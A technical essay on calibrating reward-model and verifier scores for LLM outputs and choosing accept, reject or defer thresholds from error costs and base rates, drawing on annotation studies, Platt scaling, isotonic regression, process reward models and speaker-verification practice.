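The main objection to absolute judgements is that people are better at comparing than at rating. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* with 150 Chinese paintings of three types. Five experts per type rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition, and also compared paintings in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than from ratings, with a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.80 against 0.70. Agreement was higher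 for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and aspect, and the advantage remained when both methods used the same number of judgements.

Kendall's W measures only agreement about order, so it doesn't count one expert giving mostly 2s and another mostly 4s as disagreement. That difference does affect a threshold, so the objection is stronger than it appears from the two numbers. Annotators may also use a rating scale in ways its designers didn't intend. *IntelliAsk* (2026) piloted a five-point scale for research questions, and more than 85% of the ratings were a 1 or a 5.

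However, the advantage of comparisons depends on which responses people compare. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), annotators agreed on 95% of pairs, partly because many pairs were far apart in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found much higher agreement when annotators compared three clearly different systems than when they compared six, several of them similar. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators' raw preferences agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement rose to 0.88, above the 0.79 for helpfulness ratings, after the researchers removed outlying votes, disputed pairs and pairs without a clear winner.

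Borderline cases are hard to label in both formats. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, points out that annotators have to guess when two candidates are nearly equal or when a candidate falls between two grades. Accept-or-reject labels have only one boundary between grades, but it is the one that matters for the threshold.

Comparisons can't set the zero point, however consistent they are, so the practical solution is to use them for the order and a smaller number of absolute labels for the level. Zhao and colleagues did this by using only the ratings on which experts closely agreed as fixed points. They had 45,900 comparisons and 3,750 ratings, so ratings made up less than 8% of the judgements. Two methods of converting comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 differed by an average of 0.16 points with these fixed points and 0.28 without them.

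The number of labels needed depends on what the scores lack. Suppose a reward model's scores already have the right order and unit, and lack only a constant shared by all prompts. Accept-or-reject labels for n borderline responses then determine this constant with a standard error of about 2/√n. With 400 labels the standard error is 0.1, so annotators would accept a response at the estimated zero between roughly 45% and 55% of the time. This assumes that the annotators are representative, because more labels from lenient annotators would reduce the standard error without correcting the bias.

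If each prompt also has its own offset, 400 labels can't correct them all. With offsets that typically vary by 1 point, the true acceptance rate at the estimated zero would be about 27% on some prompts and 73% on others, even if the developer knew the shared constant exactly. The reward model then has to learn how the offset depends on the prompt, which requires labels on many different prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski taught a reward model each prompt's average rating, they used more than 5,000 prompts.

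*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives some evidence on combining comparisons with absolute labels. Its reward model outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. Comparisons train it to give the preferred response the higher rating, and the labels "bad", "normal" and "good" push ratings towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Adding these labels cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. It also moved the scores of 100 excellent responses mostly into the top range and those of 100 poor ones into the bottom range. Experts had chosen these 200 responses as clear cases, so the result doesn't show how well the model rates borderline ones.

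In the same study, a model for role-playing conversations improved when 31,000 unlabelled comparisons from other fields were added to its 31,000 labelled examples. Its top-scoring response was good for 56% of the test questions, up from 51%. But half the data was still labelled, and the test measured how well the model picked the best response. None of these studies shows how small the labelled share can get before an accept threshold stops working on new prompts.

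The same annotation project can collect both kinds of judgement. In the evaluations for *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, annotators scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 before stating a preference. HelpSteer2-Preference used a similar procedure. The scores and preferences also provide different information. In 45.5% of the HelpSteer2 pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

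### Does "acceptable" mean the same for every prompt?

Rho and Lee let the value of rejecting, C(x), vary with the prompt. They expect annotators to be strict about a factual question and more tolerant of a creative one. A reward of 0 then means that half of the annotators would accept the response, whatever the prompt, but two responses that score 0 on different prompts may not be equally good. A poem with a weak line may score above 0 while a biography with one wrong date scores below 0. A developer will often want the standard to vary in this way, because the same flaw does more harm in some answers than in others.

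Annotators may become more lenient as prompts become harder. They may accept half a proof because the theorem is difficult, or accept an answer they can't check because it looks impressive. The reward model then learns a lower standard for the prompts where errors are most likely, and its zero point is correct only in that it reproduces the annotators' decisions.

Showing responses side by side can also make absolute ratings relative. HelpSteer2's annotators saw both responses when they rated them, and may have rated the better one higher and the worse one lower than they would have separately. This could help explain why almost none of the variance in HelpSteer2's ratings lies between prompts, although the paper doesn't test it and there are other possible reasons. If annotators did this, collecting ratings and preferences in one pass makes the ratings less comparable across prompts, and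 a 3 on one prompt and a 3 on another may describe responses of different quality.

Whether a response is good enough also depends on what happens if it is rejected. Rejecting a response has no consequences for an annotator, but in deployment it may leave a customer waiting a long time for a human agent or with no answer. People who would reject a mediocre answer in an annotation task might prefer it to waiting an hour. Annotators can take this into account only if the instructions describe what happens after a rejection. The instructions can also include a minimum standard that doesn't depend on difficulty, such as following every instruction in the prompt and containing no factual error, and a request to judge each response before seeing another.

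## Turning a score into a probability of being correct

Absolute labels are useful even when a developer can't retrain the verifier. The developer scores a sample of outputs, gets a trusted label for each, such as an expert's verdict or a test result, and fits a function that turns a score into the probability that the output is correct. Researchers call this calibration, but they also use the word for several adjustments that don't give that probability.

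### Other things called calibration

One of these adjustments corrects the probability that one response beats another. Suppose the reward model in the running example produces score gaps that are too large. Under prompt A, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88% probability that annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer, but they prefer it 73% of the time. Under prompt B, the formula gives 71%, but they prefer it 61% of the time. Dividing every score by 2 corrects both probabilities. Developers fit this divisor, called a temperature, on held-out comparisons.

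A's answers now score 0.6 and −0.4, and B's score 2.0 and 1.55. The comparison probabilities are right, but B's two wrong answers still outscore A's correct one. If we read σ(s) as the probability of being correct, the wrong answers get 88% and 82%, and the correct one gets 65%. No other temperature would help, because dividing the scores by a positive number changes neither their order nor their signs.

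Percentile scores, which some papers call calibrated rewards, only rank a response among a reference model's responses to the same prompt.

A third group of methods removes biases from the scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu et al., 2025) estimates the average score of responses of about the same length and subtracts it from each response's score. This needs no labels and raised the accuracy of 33 reward models on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average, but it assumes that length is unrelated to true quality. After the subtraction, responses of any given length score about zero on average, whether most of them are right or wrong. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) corrects a bias towards particular language models by adding a constant to an overrated model's scores, so that its computed win rate against another model matches the rate implied by users' votes on the website Chatbot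 Arena. This makes the comparison between the two models fairer, but both could still be wrong on a given prompt.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

The labelled outputs should resemble those the verifier will judge in deployment. The developer sets some of them aside for testing, keeping each prompt's responses together so that the test measures performance on new prompts.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

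p = σ(a·s + b)

Here s is the verifier's score and p the probability that the output is correct. Fitting means finding the a and b that make the observed labels most probable. The parameter a sets how fast p rises with s, and b shifts the score at which p is 50%, which is s = −b/a. Temperature scaling adjusts only a. If the verifier already outputs a probability q, the usual choice for s is its log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)). *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) justifies this choice on the grounds that an already calibrated q then passes through unchanged, with a = 1 and b = 0.

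Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of being correct never falls as the score rises. It sorts the outputs from lowest to highest score and uses each output's label, 0 or 1, as its initial estimate. Whenever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two into a group and gives the whole group the average of its labels. It repeats this until the estimates never fall. The table applies both methods to ten labelled outputs.

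| Score | Correct? | Isotonic estimate | Platt estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | no | 0% | 9% |
| −0.5 | no | 0% | 16% |
| 0.1 | yes | 33% | 26% |
| 0.4 | no | 33% | 32% |
| 0.9 | no | 33% | 44% |
| 1.3 | yes | 67% | 54% |
| 1.8 | yes | 67% | 66% |
| 2.2 | no | 67% | 75% |
| 2.9 | yes | 100% | 86% |
| 3.5 | yes | 100% | 92% |

The correct output at 0.1 comes before two wrong ones, so the isotonic fit merges the three and gives each a probability of one third. It also merges the outputs at 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2 and gives each two thirds. The Platt fit has a = 1.01 and b = −1.14, which puts the 50% point at a score of 1.13. The probabilities in each column add up to five, the actual number of correct outputs.

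The isotonic estimate of 100% is based on only two labels. One more wrong output at 3.7 would lower it to 67%. Isotonic regression usually fails in this way. The estimate for a step with few labels can be far off, and the top step, where accept thresholds tend to lie, often has few. If the true share of correct outputs in a step is 90%, estimating it with a standard error of 3 points takes 100 labels in that step, so a map with five such steps needs about 500.

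Platt scaling needs fewer labels because every label helps fit the same two numbers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) fitted it to a language model's verdicts on other models' answers, using between 25 and 1,600 labels, and about 100 were enough to reach the best quality. But Platt scaling fails when the true relationship between score and accuracy isn't a logistic curve. If accuracy rises to 80% at a score of 1 and then stays there, the fitted curve keeps rising, so it overstates accuracy at the highest scores however many labels the developer adds.

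Both methods also assume that the probability of being correct never falls as the score rises. If a reward model gives its highest scores to long, confident wrong answers, neither method can assign those scores a lower probability than the scores below them.

### Measuring what is left

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the test outputs into bins by predicted probability, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of its outputs that are correct:

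ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |average prediction in bin b − share correct in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. If half the outputs have predictions around 0.9 but are right 80% of the time, and the other half have predictions around 0.3 and are right 30% of the time, the ECE is 0.05.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. A prediction of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the output is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures, but a perfectly calibrated verifier can still have a high Brier score if its predictions are close to 50%.

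*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, July 2026) reports both measures for a verifier that looks up the claims in a language model's chemistry answers in databases such as PubChem. The verifier's score is the share of checked claims that pass. As a probability that the answer is right, this score was too high, with an ECE of 0.111 on 484 test answers. Platt scaling, fitted on separate answers, reduced the ECE to 0.060, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.088. The Brier score fell from 0.121 to 0.111.

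Most of these answers contain few checkable claims, so the score takes only a few values. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found the same weakness in isotonic regression when several judges' combined scores took few distinct values, and called Platt scaling the most robust default. Neither method is always better, though. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) compared them on the probabilities Llama 3.1 8B assigned to its own answers being true. On three sets of mathematics questions, the ECE after isotonic regression and Platt scaling was 0.058 and 0.059 on the first, 0.057 and 0.087 on the second, and 0.045 and 0.039 on the third, with overlapping confidence intervals each time.

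Small differences in ECE can come from chance. If 500 outputs fall evenly into ten bins and about half of them are correct, the share of correct outputs in each bin of 50 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated verifier would then have an ECE of about 0.06.

### Errors that cancel between tasks

ECE can also be zero when the probabilities are wrong for every task. Suppose a verifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to 500 programming answers and 500 legal answers. If 95% of the programming answers and 65% of the legal answers are correct, then 80% are correct overall and the ECE is 0. A developer who accepts everything at 0.8 expects one error in five, but legal users get more than one in three. The ECE is 0.15 for each task when computed separately, because 0.8 is too low for programming and too high for law.

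Platt scaling on the pooled data would leave this verifier as it is, because its average prediction already matches its average accuracy. The maths study suggests that such differences can be large. Its Platt fits had nearly the same slope on all three sets of questions (0.53 to 0.57), but the intercepts b were 0.48, 0.43 and −1.74. The same raw confidence therefore implied odds of being right on the third set that were about one-ninth of those on the other two.

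A change in difficulty can have the same effect within one subject. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their map on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems and then used it unchanged while they trained a small language model. The ECE on that model's answers was 0.074. In a second run, they trained only on problems that the model mostly failed. The average predicted probability in that run was 0.28, but 17% of the answers were correct, so the ECE was at least 0.11, the difference between the two.

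### Adding information to the score

A map that uses only the score must give equal probabilities to equal scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that the same reward score may imply different probabilities for a coding question and a creative one. The map can rate A's correct answer above B's wrong ones only if it also uses information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Platt scaling can easily take more inputs, such as the task. A separate intercept b for each task corrects a verifier that scores law answers too high and programming answers too low. A separate slope a for each task also allows the score to be more informative about correctness in one task than in another. With three tasks, the model has six parameters, and each task needs its own labels.

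The prompt's average score can be another input:

p = σ(a·s + c·m + b)

Here m is the mean score of some other responses to the same prompt. If c is 0, only the raw score matters. If c equals −a, the formula uses the difference between the response's score and the prompt's mean, which removes the prompt offset. If c is positive, a high mean counts as evidence that the prompt is easy. The labels determine which value of c fits best. Subtracting the mean made selection worse in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, so developers shouldn't fix c at −a in advance.

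*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) uses similar inputs for questions with several candidate answers. Besides the score, its logistic regression receives the candidate's rank, its score relative to the average and spread of the others, and the highest score in the group. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) first predicts the label from the score and the length of the response, then applies isotonic regression to that prediction. If a judge overrates long answers, the first step can learn to correct for this, as long as the labelled sample contains long answers that are wrong.

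Agreement among samples is useful when the language model can answer the same question several times. Polat and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and flagged a claim as unreliable when the answers disagreed. On formulas of rare molecules, this check caught 86% of the errors. On formation energies, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms, it flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers, including 94% of the correct ones, because the model's numbers varied whether or not the chosen answer was right. A developer who adds agreement to the map should therefore let its weight vary by task.

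### Process reward models overstate success

A process reward model often scores each step of a solution with a probability, which is meant to be the chance that a language model continuing from that step will reach the right final answer. This chance depends on which language model continues, but the process reward model is given only the problem and the steps so far.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a process reward model's score into two parts. Suppose the model gives 0.85 to a half-finished solution. The strong language model that generated its training labels would finish the solution correctly 80% of the time, but the weaker one in deployment would do so only 30% of the time. The total error is 0.55, of which 0.05 comes from imperfect training and 0.50 from the change of language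 model. In the paper's experiments, errors on familiar problems centred on zero when the same language model supplied the labels and the continuations. When a weaker model wrote the continuations, the predictions were too high on average.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured the problem and corrected it. They had a language model write eight solutions to each of 500 mathematics questions, then eight continuations from every step of every solution. They labelled each step with the share of its continuations that reached the right answer. Their main process reward model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, chosen because it was among the best open ones. Before correction, it overestimated the chance of reaching the right answer for all six language models they tested.

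The first methods tried were temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the success rate in its bin. They helped when nearly all predictions were too high by a similar amount, but did badly on problems from the AIME competition, which were harder than the questions used for fitting. These methods use only the score, so they can't correct for that difference in difficulty.

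Park and colleagues therefore retrained a small part of the process reward model itself, which can use the text of the problem. Instead of one number, it predicts three quantiles of the success probability, at 10%, 50% and 90%. The true success probability should lie below the first of these in a tenth of cases. To learn the quantile at level β, the training minimises

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

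where r is the prediction and p the measured success rate. At β = 0.1, predicting too high costs nine times as much as predicting too low by the same amount, so the prediction ends up cautious.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, May 2026) proposes a different correction. When quantiles are learned separately, the predicted 60% quantile can come out below the 50% one, which is impossible for true quantiles. The paper's method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. In one dimension, the optimal mapping keeps points in order, so the learned quantiles stay in order too, from the most pessimistic estimate to the most optimistic. The table shows the ECE in both studies for the same process reward model. MATH500 is a set of problems similar to those used for fitting.

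| Solutions from | Problems | Park: before | Park: quantile regression | Ma: before | Ma: quantile regression | Ma: optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH500 | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.440 | 0.384 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH500 | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.171 | 0.087 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AIME | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.575 | 0.514 | 0.088 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AIME | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.564 | 0.473 | 0.301 |
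| R1-Qwen 7B | AIME | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.770 | 0.433 | 0.423 |

Optimal transport did better than quantile regression in Ma and colleagues' comparison, but they used a simpler version of quantile regression that trained one layer on stored representations. The uncorrected errors also differ between the studies, so the columns can't be compared across them. Ma and colleagues' MATH500 results include the questions used for fitting, which makes the figures look better than they would on new questions. On AIME, an error of 0.3 or 0.4 remained for most of the language models, which is far too large for setting an accept threshold. Optimal transport also depends on the quality of the original scores. With ReasonEval-7B, another process reward model, it raised the Brier score for Qwen 2.5 7B's solutions on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

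A threshold should also use the mean of the predicted distribution rather than the median. Suppose that, of the half-finished solutions a process reward model can't distinguish, 60% never lead to the right answer and 40% always do. The calibrated probability is the mean, 0.4, because solutions from this group succeed 40% of the time, while the median is 0. Ma and colleagues used the mean for optimal transport and the median for quantile regression, which may also have affected their comparison.

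Overstated probabilities can lead to bad decisions even when the ranking is good. Park and colleagues used the probabilities to decide how many drafts to write. If each draft is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct draft among N is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so reaching a target chance C takes N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) drafts. For a 99% target, that is 2 drafts at p = 0.9 and 44 at p = 0.1. On MATH500 with Llama 3.2 1B, the system wrote about one draft per question using the uncorrected scores and got 23% right. Using the corrected scores, it wrote 64% of the 64-draft maximum and got 46% right, close to the 48% from always writing all 64.

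### Calibrated but useless

The lowest ECE in the table, 0.004, was easy to achieve because Llama 3.2 1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems. A process reward model that always predicted zero would have had about the same ECE.

A verifier can be calibrated in this sense by always giving the base rate, which is the share of outputs that are correct. In the chemistry study, 81% of the test answers were correct, so a verifier that scored every answer 0.81 would have had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, lower than the 0.060 measured after Platt scaling. But because every answer would get the same score, a threshold of 0.80 would accept them all and a threshold of 0.82 would reject them all.

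Such a verifier lacks sharpness, which is how often a calibrated score lies near enough to 0 or 1 to settle the decision. The Brier score penalises a lack of sharpness. For a perfectly calibrated verifier, it equals the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Always predicting 0.81 gives a Brier score of 0.154. The Platt-scaled chemistry verifier has a score of 0.111, so it separates right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

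*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. It reported each tool's expected calibration error (ECE), as well as the share of fake references the tool flagged and the share of real ones it flagged by mistake. These two shares, combined with the fact that 54% of the references were fake, give the probability that a reference is fake after each verdict.

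| Tool | ECE | Fakes flagged | Real ones flagged | Chance of being fake if flagged | Chance of being fake if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 0.082 | 22% | 4% | 86% | 49% |
| bibtex-updater | 0.395 | 82% | 5% | 95% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.041 | 92% | 16% | 87% | 11% |

The first tool only checks whether a reference's DOI, its permanent identifier, exists. Its ECE is low, but it leaves 86% of the references unflagged, with about an even chance of being fake. The second tool's confidence values are far from its accuracy, yet its verdicts are much more informative. A developer could replace those values with the last two percentages in its row and remove most of the error. No such replacement would improve the DOI lookup, because calibration can't add information that the verdict doesn't contain. (Kim and colleagues built bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark,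 so it may do less well on other references.)

On some judging tasks, the scores of today's best models contain almost no information to calibrate. In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model predicts which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* reports an estimated human agreement of 77% on these pairs. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark includes only labels they felt strongly confident about. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

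A model that guesses on every pair and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated on this task, with a Brier score of 0.25. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% is also calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. A developer who wanted to act only on verdicts with a 90% chance of being right could not use either model. Platt scaling on more labels would estimate the 60% more precisely without raising it. More effort might help, since one commenter on the post estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal and noted that the models used few tokens. Until a model's confidence scores separate its reliable verdicts from the rest, the developer would have to send all 92 pairs to a human expert.

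## Choosing the threshold from the costs of error

A requirement such as a 90% chance of being right should follow from how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a bad answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the right threshold is 90%. If the two errors are equally harmful, it is 50%.

### From costs to a probability

Let p be the calibrated probability that an output is acceptable, C_FA the cost of a false accept and C_FR the cost of a false reject. Accepting does harm only if the output is bad, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Rejecting does harm only if the output is good, so its expected cost is p × C_FR. A developer should accept when

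(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_FR, or equivalently p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs 9 and rejecting a correct one costs 1. The threshold is then 0.9, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. At p = 0.95, accepting has an expected cost of 0.45 and rejecting 0.95, so accepting is better. At p = 0.8, accepting has an expected cost of 1.8 and rejecting 0.8, so rejecting is better.

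*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) derives this rule from decision theory and recommends setting the costs with experts in the task. Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold, so a developer who can't put a number on either one can instead estimate how many good answers they would reject to stop one bad one. A rough estimate is often enough. If a false accept is 5 times as costly as a false reject, the threshold is 0.83, and if it is 20 times as costly, 0.95.

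When some errors are much worse than others, the probability that an answer is correct isn't enough to decide whether to accept it. Suppose a false reject costs 1, accepting a minor error costs 1 and accepting a serious error costs 200. If an answer has a 15% chance of a minor error and no chance of a serious one, the expected cost is 0.15 for accepting it and 0.85 for rejecting it, so the developer should accept it. If another answer has a 1% chance of a serious error and no chance of a minor one, the expected cost is 2 for accepting it and 0.99 for rejecting it, so the developer should reject it, even though it is more likely to be correct.

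The rule also depends on how good p is. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that calibration guarantees only the best decisions possible from the score alone, and that someone who looked at the output itself might do much better. Poor calibration can also be harmless. If a verifier reports 0.97 for outputs that are correct 93% of the time, a developer with a threshold of 0.9 still makes the right decision. Ferrer and Ramos therefore compare verifiers by the cost of the resulting decisions, and use calibration error only to identify what needs fixing.

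### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A system can also defer, like the doctor in Ferrer's example who can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. Suppose a human check costs 0.5 per output and always gives the right answer, while accepting a wrong output costs 9 and rejecting a correct one costs 1. If p is the probability that the output is correct, rejecting costs p on average, deferring costs 0.5 and accepting costs 9 × (1 − p). Rejecting is cheapest when p is below 0.5, and accepting is cheapest when p is above 1 − 0.5/9, or about 0.944. Between those values, the system should defer.

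The Platt scaling example has ten labelled outputs, with probabilities from 9% to 92%. With a single threshold of 90%, the system accepts only the output at 92% and rejects the other nine, for a total expected cost of 4.80. With deferral, it rejects the five outputs below 50% and sends the other five to a person, for a total expected cost of 3.77, including 2.50 for the checks.

How often the system should defer depends on the cost of deferral. If that cost is 0.1, the system should defer everything between 0.1 and 0.989. If it is 0.9 or more, the system should never defer, because the lower-cost choice between accepting and rejecting always has an expected cost of 0.9 or less. The cost of deferral should include the delay to the user as well as the reviewer's time, so it may rise when the queue gets long.

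Reviewers also make mistakes. If they approve 10% of bad outputs and reject 5% of good ones, the expected cost of deferring is 0.5 + 0.1 × 9 × (1 − p) + 0.05 × p. The range worth deferring then shrinks from 0.5–0.944 to about 0.76–0.93, so a developer who assumes reviewers are always right will send them too many cases.

### Separating the evidence from the base rate

A calibrated probability combines the evidence in the score with the base rate. Researchers in speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, keep these apart. The share of genuine callers may be very different at a bank and in a police investigation, and nobody can work it out from the recordings. Their verifiers therefore report a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a score is among good outputs than among bad ones:

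LR(s) = P(s | good) / P(s | bad)

If 6% of good outputs and 2% of bad ones get a particular score, its likelihood ratio is 3. With a base rate of π, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an output with score s is good as LR(s) × π / (1 − π). Accepting is right when these odds are at least C_FA / C_FR. Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, write the condition with logarithms:

ln LR(s) ≥ ln(C_FA / C_FR) − ln(π / (1 − π))

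The first term on the right contains only the costs, and the second contains only the base rate. With costs of 9 and 1, the thresholds are as follows.

| Share of outputs that are correct | Threshold for the likelihood ratio | Threshold for its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 36 | 3.58 |

In every row, the system accepts an output when its probability of being correct is at least 0.9, but the evidence needed to reach 0.9 is 16 times as strong in the last row as in the first.

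A probability fitted at one base rate is wrong at another. Suppose a developer fits Platt scaling on data where 80% of outputs are correct, and it gives a new output a 0.9 probability of being correct. The odds are 9 to 1, and dividing by the base-rate odds of 4 to 1 leaves a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If only 20% of outputs are correct in deployment, the base-rate odds are 0.25, so the new output's odds become 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56, which is a probability of 36%.

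The same correction gives a threshold on the raw score. Half of the ten outputs in the Platt example were correct, so the base-rate odds were 1 and the fitted log-odds, 1.01 × s − 1.14, are already the log-likelihood ratio. The raw threshold is 3.30 at a base rate of 50%, 1.93 at 80% and 4.68 at 20%, which is higher than any of the ten scores. This correction assumes that the score distributions of good and bad outputs stay the same. If the base rate falls because the prompts have become harder, wrong answers may also have become more convincing, and changing π alone would not correct for that.

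Precision also depends on the base rate. These figures are for a verifier that passes 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones.

| Good outputs in 1,000 | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

With costs of 9 and 1, using this verifier in the last row costs 95 × 9 + 5 × 1 = 860, while rejecting all 1,000 outputs costs 50. The verifier separates good outputs from bad equally well in all three rows.

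The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had a service called ORES that scored each edit for how likely it was to be damaging. Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* (2017) describes a threshold that flagged 90% of damaging edits on English Wikipedia and 21% of the others. Only 13% of the flagged edits were damaging, because damaging edits made up just 3 to 4% of the total. Volunteers would have checked seven or eight flagged edits for each damaging one they found, which is reasonable if a check takes seconds and the alternative is leaving vandalism in place. The same threshold would have been unsuitable for automatic removal, because it would have removed six or seven good edits for each damaging one.

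### Cutting the raw score directly

A developer can also skip probabilities, try every possible threshold on the raw scores of some labelled outputs, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. If a higher score always means an output is more likely to be good, some raw threshold makes the same decisions as the probability rule.

Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, argue against this. Their first objection is that a raw threshold is fixed, whereas a threshold on a likelihood ratio changes with the costs and the base rate. A developer who keeps the labelled scores can repeat the search with new costs in seconds, so the objection matters more when costs differ from one request to the next, for example when the same verifier checks answers about drug doses and about films, or when many customers with different costs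 use it.

They are more critical of choosing a raw threshold to fix the false accept rate, say at 1%. This avoids having to state costs, but they argue that a badly chosen rate does the same damage as badly chosen costs. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, prove that if calibrated log-likelihood-ratios are normally distributed for bad outputs, they are also normally distributed for good ones, with the opposite mean and the same variance, which is twice the mean for good outputs. For example, suppose good outputs average 2 and bad ones −2, both with a standard deviation of 2. A false accept rate of 1% then requires a threshold of 2.65, a likelihood ratio of about 14. If 80% of outputs are good, this threshold is best when a false accept costs 57 times as much as a false reject. If 20% are good, it is best when a false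 accept costs only 3.5 times as much. A developer who uses the 1% limit in both settings is therefore acting as if the cost of a false accept relative to a false reject had changed by a factor of 16.

Brümmer and colleagues also object that the false accept rate is exactly 1% only on the data used to set the threshold. They concede that no calibration method has a guarantee on unseen data either, so this is not a reason to prefer likelihood ratios. (Another way of choosing a threshold can provide a statistical guarantee on a limit on errors, under further assumptions.) They conclude that the only advantage of setting a threshold on the raw score is its "perceived simplicity".

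For a product with one fixed use, though, a raw threshold is simpler, because the developer has one number to explain and no fitted curve that can be wrong. Some evidence also suggests that tuning for one use gives better decisions. Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, converted speaker-verification scores to log-likelihood-ratios with a straight line, as Platt scaling does. The line could not fit well everywhere. The standard fit did better at low thresholds, and a fit that gave more weight to high thresholds did better at high ones. The evaluation used only two thresholds, 4.59 and 6.91, and the second fit had the lower error cost. They still calibrated their scores, but a developer who searches for the best raw threshold also concentrates on the region that matters. They had about 120 million scores, and they warn that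 the result may not hold with little calibration data.

Having few labels is a weaker reason to use the raw score than it seems, because the best raw threshold can depend on a single output. In the ten-output example, with costs of 9 and 1, any raw threshold between 2.2 and 2.9 gives the lowest total cost, 3, by accepting the two highest-scoring outputs and rejecting three correct ones. The lower end of that range depends entirely on the wrong output at 2.2. If another wrong output scored 3.0, the best threshold would be above 3.0. Platt scaling, which puts the threshold at 3.30, depends less on any single output. Fixing the false accept rate does save some labels, because it requires only bad outputs. These are sometimes easier to collect, as Brümmer and colleagues note for recordings of different speakers.

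All of these methods require enough errors near the threshold. As a rule of thumb, Brümmer and de Villiers recommend at least 30 false accepts and 30 false rejects at the chosen threshold, both in the data used to set it and in the data used to test it. At a false accept rate of 1%, getting 30 false accepts takes 3,000 bad outputs in each set. Speaker-verification researchers can create more bad examples by pairing recordings of different people, but a developer who needs an expert to judge each output has no similarly easy way to get more.

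In 2010, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology changed the error costs and base rate in its regular speaker recognition evaluation, which raised the log-likelihood-ratio threshold from about 2.3 to 6.9. The new threshold was easy to calculate, but systems now had to recognise likelihood ratios of 1,000 to 1 reliably. Brümmer and de Villiers report that participants did not at first know how to calibrate their systems, and that the institute had underestimated how many test cases it needed. Changing a threshold by formula is therefore useful only within the range that the labelled data cover.

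### Measuring the loss from a misplaced threshold

A verifier can separate good outputs from bad very well and still lead to terrible decisions if the threshold is wrong, as Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021), in *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*, point out. To find out how much of the cost comes from the threshold, a developer calculates the average cost per output on labelled test data:

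cost = π × C_FR × (false reject rate) + (1 − π) × C_FA × (false accept rate)

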